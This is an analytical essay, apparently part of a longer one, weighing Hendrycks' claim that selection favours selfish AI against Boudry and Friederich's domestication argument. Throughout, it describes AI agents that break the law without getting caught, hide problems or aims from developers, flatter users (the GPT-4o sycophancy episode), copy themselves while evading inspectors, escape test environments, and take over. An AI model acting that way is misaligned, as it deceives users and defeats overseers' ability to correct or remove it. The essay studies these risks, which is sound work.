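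His other premise is that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon lose out. Hendrycks expects something similar among AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent deeply involved in a company's daily work will also outlast one that the company can easily switch off. It can do so without having worked out that staying on would be useful, unlike an agent that preserves itself for instrumental reasons.

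Many animals help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that the reasons would apply between AI systems and people. Vampire bats give blood to hungry members of their group, who may later return the favour. People would have little to offer a far more capable AI in return. Animals also help their relatives, which selection favours when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so kin selection favors helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. An AI has almost none of its information in common with people but all of it in common with an exact copy of itself, so kin selection would make AI systems help each other.

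One weakness of the argument is that Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, as any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless often meets this definition, even if it has no concept of a human. So does a steam drill that replaces workers. Successful AI systems will plausibly be selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they will deceive people or resist human control.

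### How fast a small advantage spreads

An invented example shows how powerful selection can be. Companies use many copies of an AI agent, and 1% of the copies belong to a new variant. In each round, companies decide which copies to keep and replace the rest with more of those they kept. They retain the new variant 10% more often than its rivals. If its share is p, its share after the next round is

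new share = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p)

The ratio of new copies to old ones starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 rounds.

| Round | Share of the new variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

If a round takes a week, the variant goes from rare to nearly universal in under two years. The calculation is the same whatever the variant does. The variant may be more careful if companies keep agents that repair software without breaking anything else, but it may hide problems if they keep the agents that report the fewest.

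The outcome also depends on whether anyone removes the variant. If inspectors find and delete 10% of its copies in each round, the growth factor falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the variant slowly disappears. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every copy, as long as the copies they miss are no better at hiding than the ones they catch.

### Blind and guided selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Populations can differ in how accurately they copy features, for example, or in how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than on luck. Another of his dimensions is whether small changes have small effects on success. Boudry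 and Friederich compare AI with typical animals and plants on several such dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical animals and plants | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely changes that engineers choose |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Where features come from | Parents | Any earlier system, including a competitor's |
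| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

They argue that natural selection acts less strongly on AI when developers borrow features freely, because borrowing mixes separate lines of descent. This is one of their weaker points. Bacteria also borrow genes from unrelated bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that this lets them acquire resistance to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation. If one company's sales agent discovers a manipulative technique that works, competitors can copy the technique without copying the agent. Borrowing makes selection act more on single features than on whole systems, but it can also help a harmful feature spread faster.

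Foresight is a more important difference. Engineers can leave out a change they expect to make a model deceptive, whereas mutations occur whether or not they will do harm. But engineers often can't predict what a change will do, as when fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o praise Nazis. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that neural networks are hard to understand, and compare AI developers to breeders who knew nothing about genetics. Such breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but they could still decide which plants to grow again. Boudry and Friederich consider this control over selection more important than control over variation.

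Their main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems evolve, but his evidence that evolution produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's definition because they vary, inherit their parents' features and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have made most of them friendly by refusing to breed from those that bite.

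Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argued that competition largely dictates what developers choose, so their choices amount to natural selection. A company that rejects selfish systems may lose to one that doesn't. He also cited Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold. But it does matter for predicting traits. For example, predicting whether a puppy will grow up friendly requires knowing who chose its parents and why.

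Selfishness usually evolves in wild animals because nobody stops selfish individuals from reproducing. By the three-step test, guided selection removes that cause. Competition between developers could favor selfishness instead, but only if selfish systems serve their customers or owners better, or seem to.

### Domestication and competition

Boudry and Friederich therefore think that domestication is the best comparison for AI. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. (AI now writes much of the code for new models, but companies still make these decisions.)

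A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) points out that even friendly breeds keep some of their ancestors' drives. Cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. AI has no wild ancestor, but human writing plays a somewhat similar role, since a language model can pick up self-protective behaviour from it before post-training.

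Hendrycks thinks competition between developers has already made AI less safe, by leading them to replace programs whose rules they could read with more capable networks that they understand less well. Boudry and Friederich reply that some industries became safer while companies competed. Airlines had to reassure passengers who feared crashes, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became much safer, partly because of strict regulation.

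These examples refute any general rule that competition erodes safety. But a plane crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported, whereas an AI agent that quietly breaks the law for a customer harms other people and may please that customer. Boudry and Friederich mention two further differences, that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. They accept that both make AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why either would favour selfishness in particular.

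Another objection is that a capable AI, unlike a dog, could work out what developers are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. This is a good reply if the objection is meant to explain how selfishness first arises. But an AI might also hide some other unintended aim, such as finishing its task no matter what harm that causes, to keep developers from changing it. Selection by visible behaviour would then favour the systems that hid such aims best.

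### Selecting a model by user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had helped to select. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's reinforcement learning included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company then let a small number of users try the trained model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and decided to trust the users' reactions.

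OpenAI finished releasing the new version of its model on 25 April. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. The company concluded that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

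Hendrycks warned in 2023 that rewarding models for human approval could teach them to tell people what they want to hear. He was right, and the episode also shows that competition for users can favour a trait that harms those users. But it fits domestication better than blind selection, because people chose the reward, decided to release the model, and withdrew it within days. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model tried to prevent its withdrawal.

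The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring, because the flattery was so obvious. A model that flattered users slightly more than its rivals might have kept its advantage for years, and in the invented example a 10% advantage was enough to take over. The breeders would have selected for approval when they meant to select for helpfulness, and this could have happened without anyone wanting a flattering model or the model wanting anything.

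### Is gradient descent like selective breeding?

OpenAI trained models and then selected among the finished ones. According to a 2026 proposal, training by gradient descent is itself more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose both the situations in which a model learns and the behaviour they reward. Breeders likewise decide where animals live and which of them reproduce.

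Dogs are the proposal's most encouraging example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. In dogs, seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression.

Selective breeding also resembles AI training in a way that human learning doesn't. Developers can choose what to reward, much as breeders can select for traits that would be useless in the wild, such as being small enough to fit in a teacup. Parents, by contrast, have no control over what a child's brain finds rewarding, and human brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating.

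Developers have more control than breeders in one respect. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear by chance, whereas a developer can use gradient descent to change the network directly. This makes it easier to remove an unwanted behaviour, if the developer has noticed it.

The proposal's author admits several limits. A model may understand what its developers want without wanting it, and companies may reward the wrong thing, such as flattery that sells well. Even a well-bred dog might not be safe if it became superintelligent, because it could love human company and still decide to replace people with better owners. Gradient descent also has effects that neither breeding nor human learning would lead us to expect, such as the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. The author therefore concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on trained models.

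In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes a more basic objection to comparisons with domestic animals from Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who work on evolution and AI. They point out that people bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or milk, which didn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that let people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But agents that can use computers have ways to resist control that chess programs lack. Dogs are good evidence that selection can produce friendliness, but because nobody has bred an animal cleverer than its breeder, they are not good evidence that friendliness will survive a large increase in intelligence.

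### Systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich make one large concession to Hendrycks, which is that AI systems could become feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. If AI systems escaped and copied themselves without human supervision, with some variation between copies, they would compete for computing power and other resources. After many generations, the survivors might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. Copying alone would not be enough. Most computer viruses copy themselves but evolve very little because they don't mutate. A highly intelligent system might also plan its own changes instead of leaving them to blind selection, which would make the process less Darwinian but not necessarily safer for people.

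The dispute is now mainly about how close such a situation is. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. An early example of an ecosystem was Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, as did defences against them.

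Boudry says Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent, has a language model rewrite it, and tests whether the new version is better. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people wrote the coding tests that determine which agents produce successors.

Müller and colleagues also argue that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and that this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to the thousands of medieval farmers who each selected their own crops. He thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop in one dangerous direction. That is plausible for typical systems, but a single careless or malicious person could still release an agent that copies itself, and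 Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point.

Removing such agents would be difficult. Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply, and Müller and colleagues expect imperfect controls on AI to have the same effect. In the invented example, deleting 10% of the copies was enough to make the variant decline. If a further change hid a few copies from the inspectors, those copies would keep their growth factor of 1.1 while the others declined, and the population would become harder to remove.

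Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely kill off all their hosts. He acknowledges an exception, since humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would face capable opponents. His forecast depends on the defenders having AI at least about as good as the feral systems.

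The two sides continued the argument in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle ignores the cost of giving up useful technology, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. One reader told him that an AI agent system had already broken out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Such an escape is dangerous in itself, but it is evolution only if the system also makes varied copies that compete over many generations.

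Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators measure how far an AI system and the software around it have acquired the ingredients of evolution, so that they know when to restrict copying. Without such measurements, people could agree that breeding is safer than an ecosystem and still disagree about which one they are looking at.

### What the gorilla comparison supports

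An AI that nobody had selected for selfishness could still gain power over people. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans do, because humans are more intelligent.

The comparison between gorillas and humans supports the conclusion that a less capable group can come to depend on a more capable one. But a lone person in a forest has little power over a gorilla, because humans became dominant by cooperating, making tools and building up knowledge over generations. AI systems could have similar advantages if people give them tools and let many copies work together. Gorillas did not design humans and could not test or restrict them. People can do all of this with AI, as long as they keep control of the systems and can detect when something is wrong.

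The gorilla comparison leaves the AI's motives open. Boudry objects that natural selection shaped both gorillas and humans, and that an equally intelligent AI might have quite different aims, or none. This is a fair objection to the inference that an AI would want to dominate us. But Hendrycks points out that most people have no wish to harm gorillas, which are at risk because their needs conflict with human aims. A farmer who clears a forest to grow food can destroy a gorilla's home without thinking about gorillas. An AI could do comparable harm while pursuing an aim that people gave it, if that aim conflicted with other people's needs.

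Humans also set aside parks for gorillas and pay rangers to protect them. Greater intelligence lets people either clear the forest or guard it, and their choice depends on what they want.
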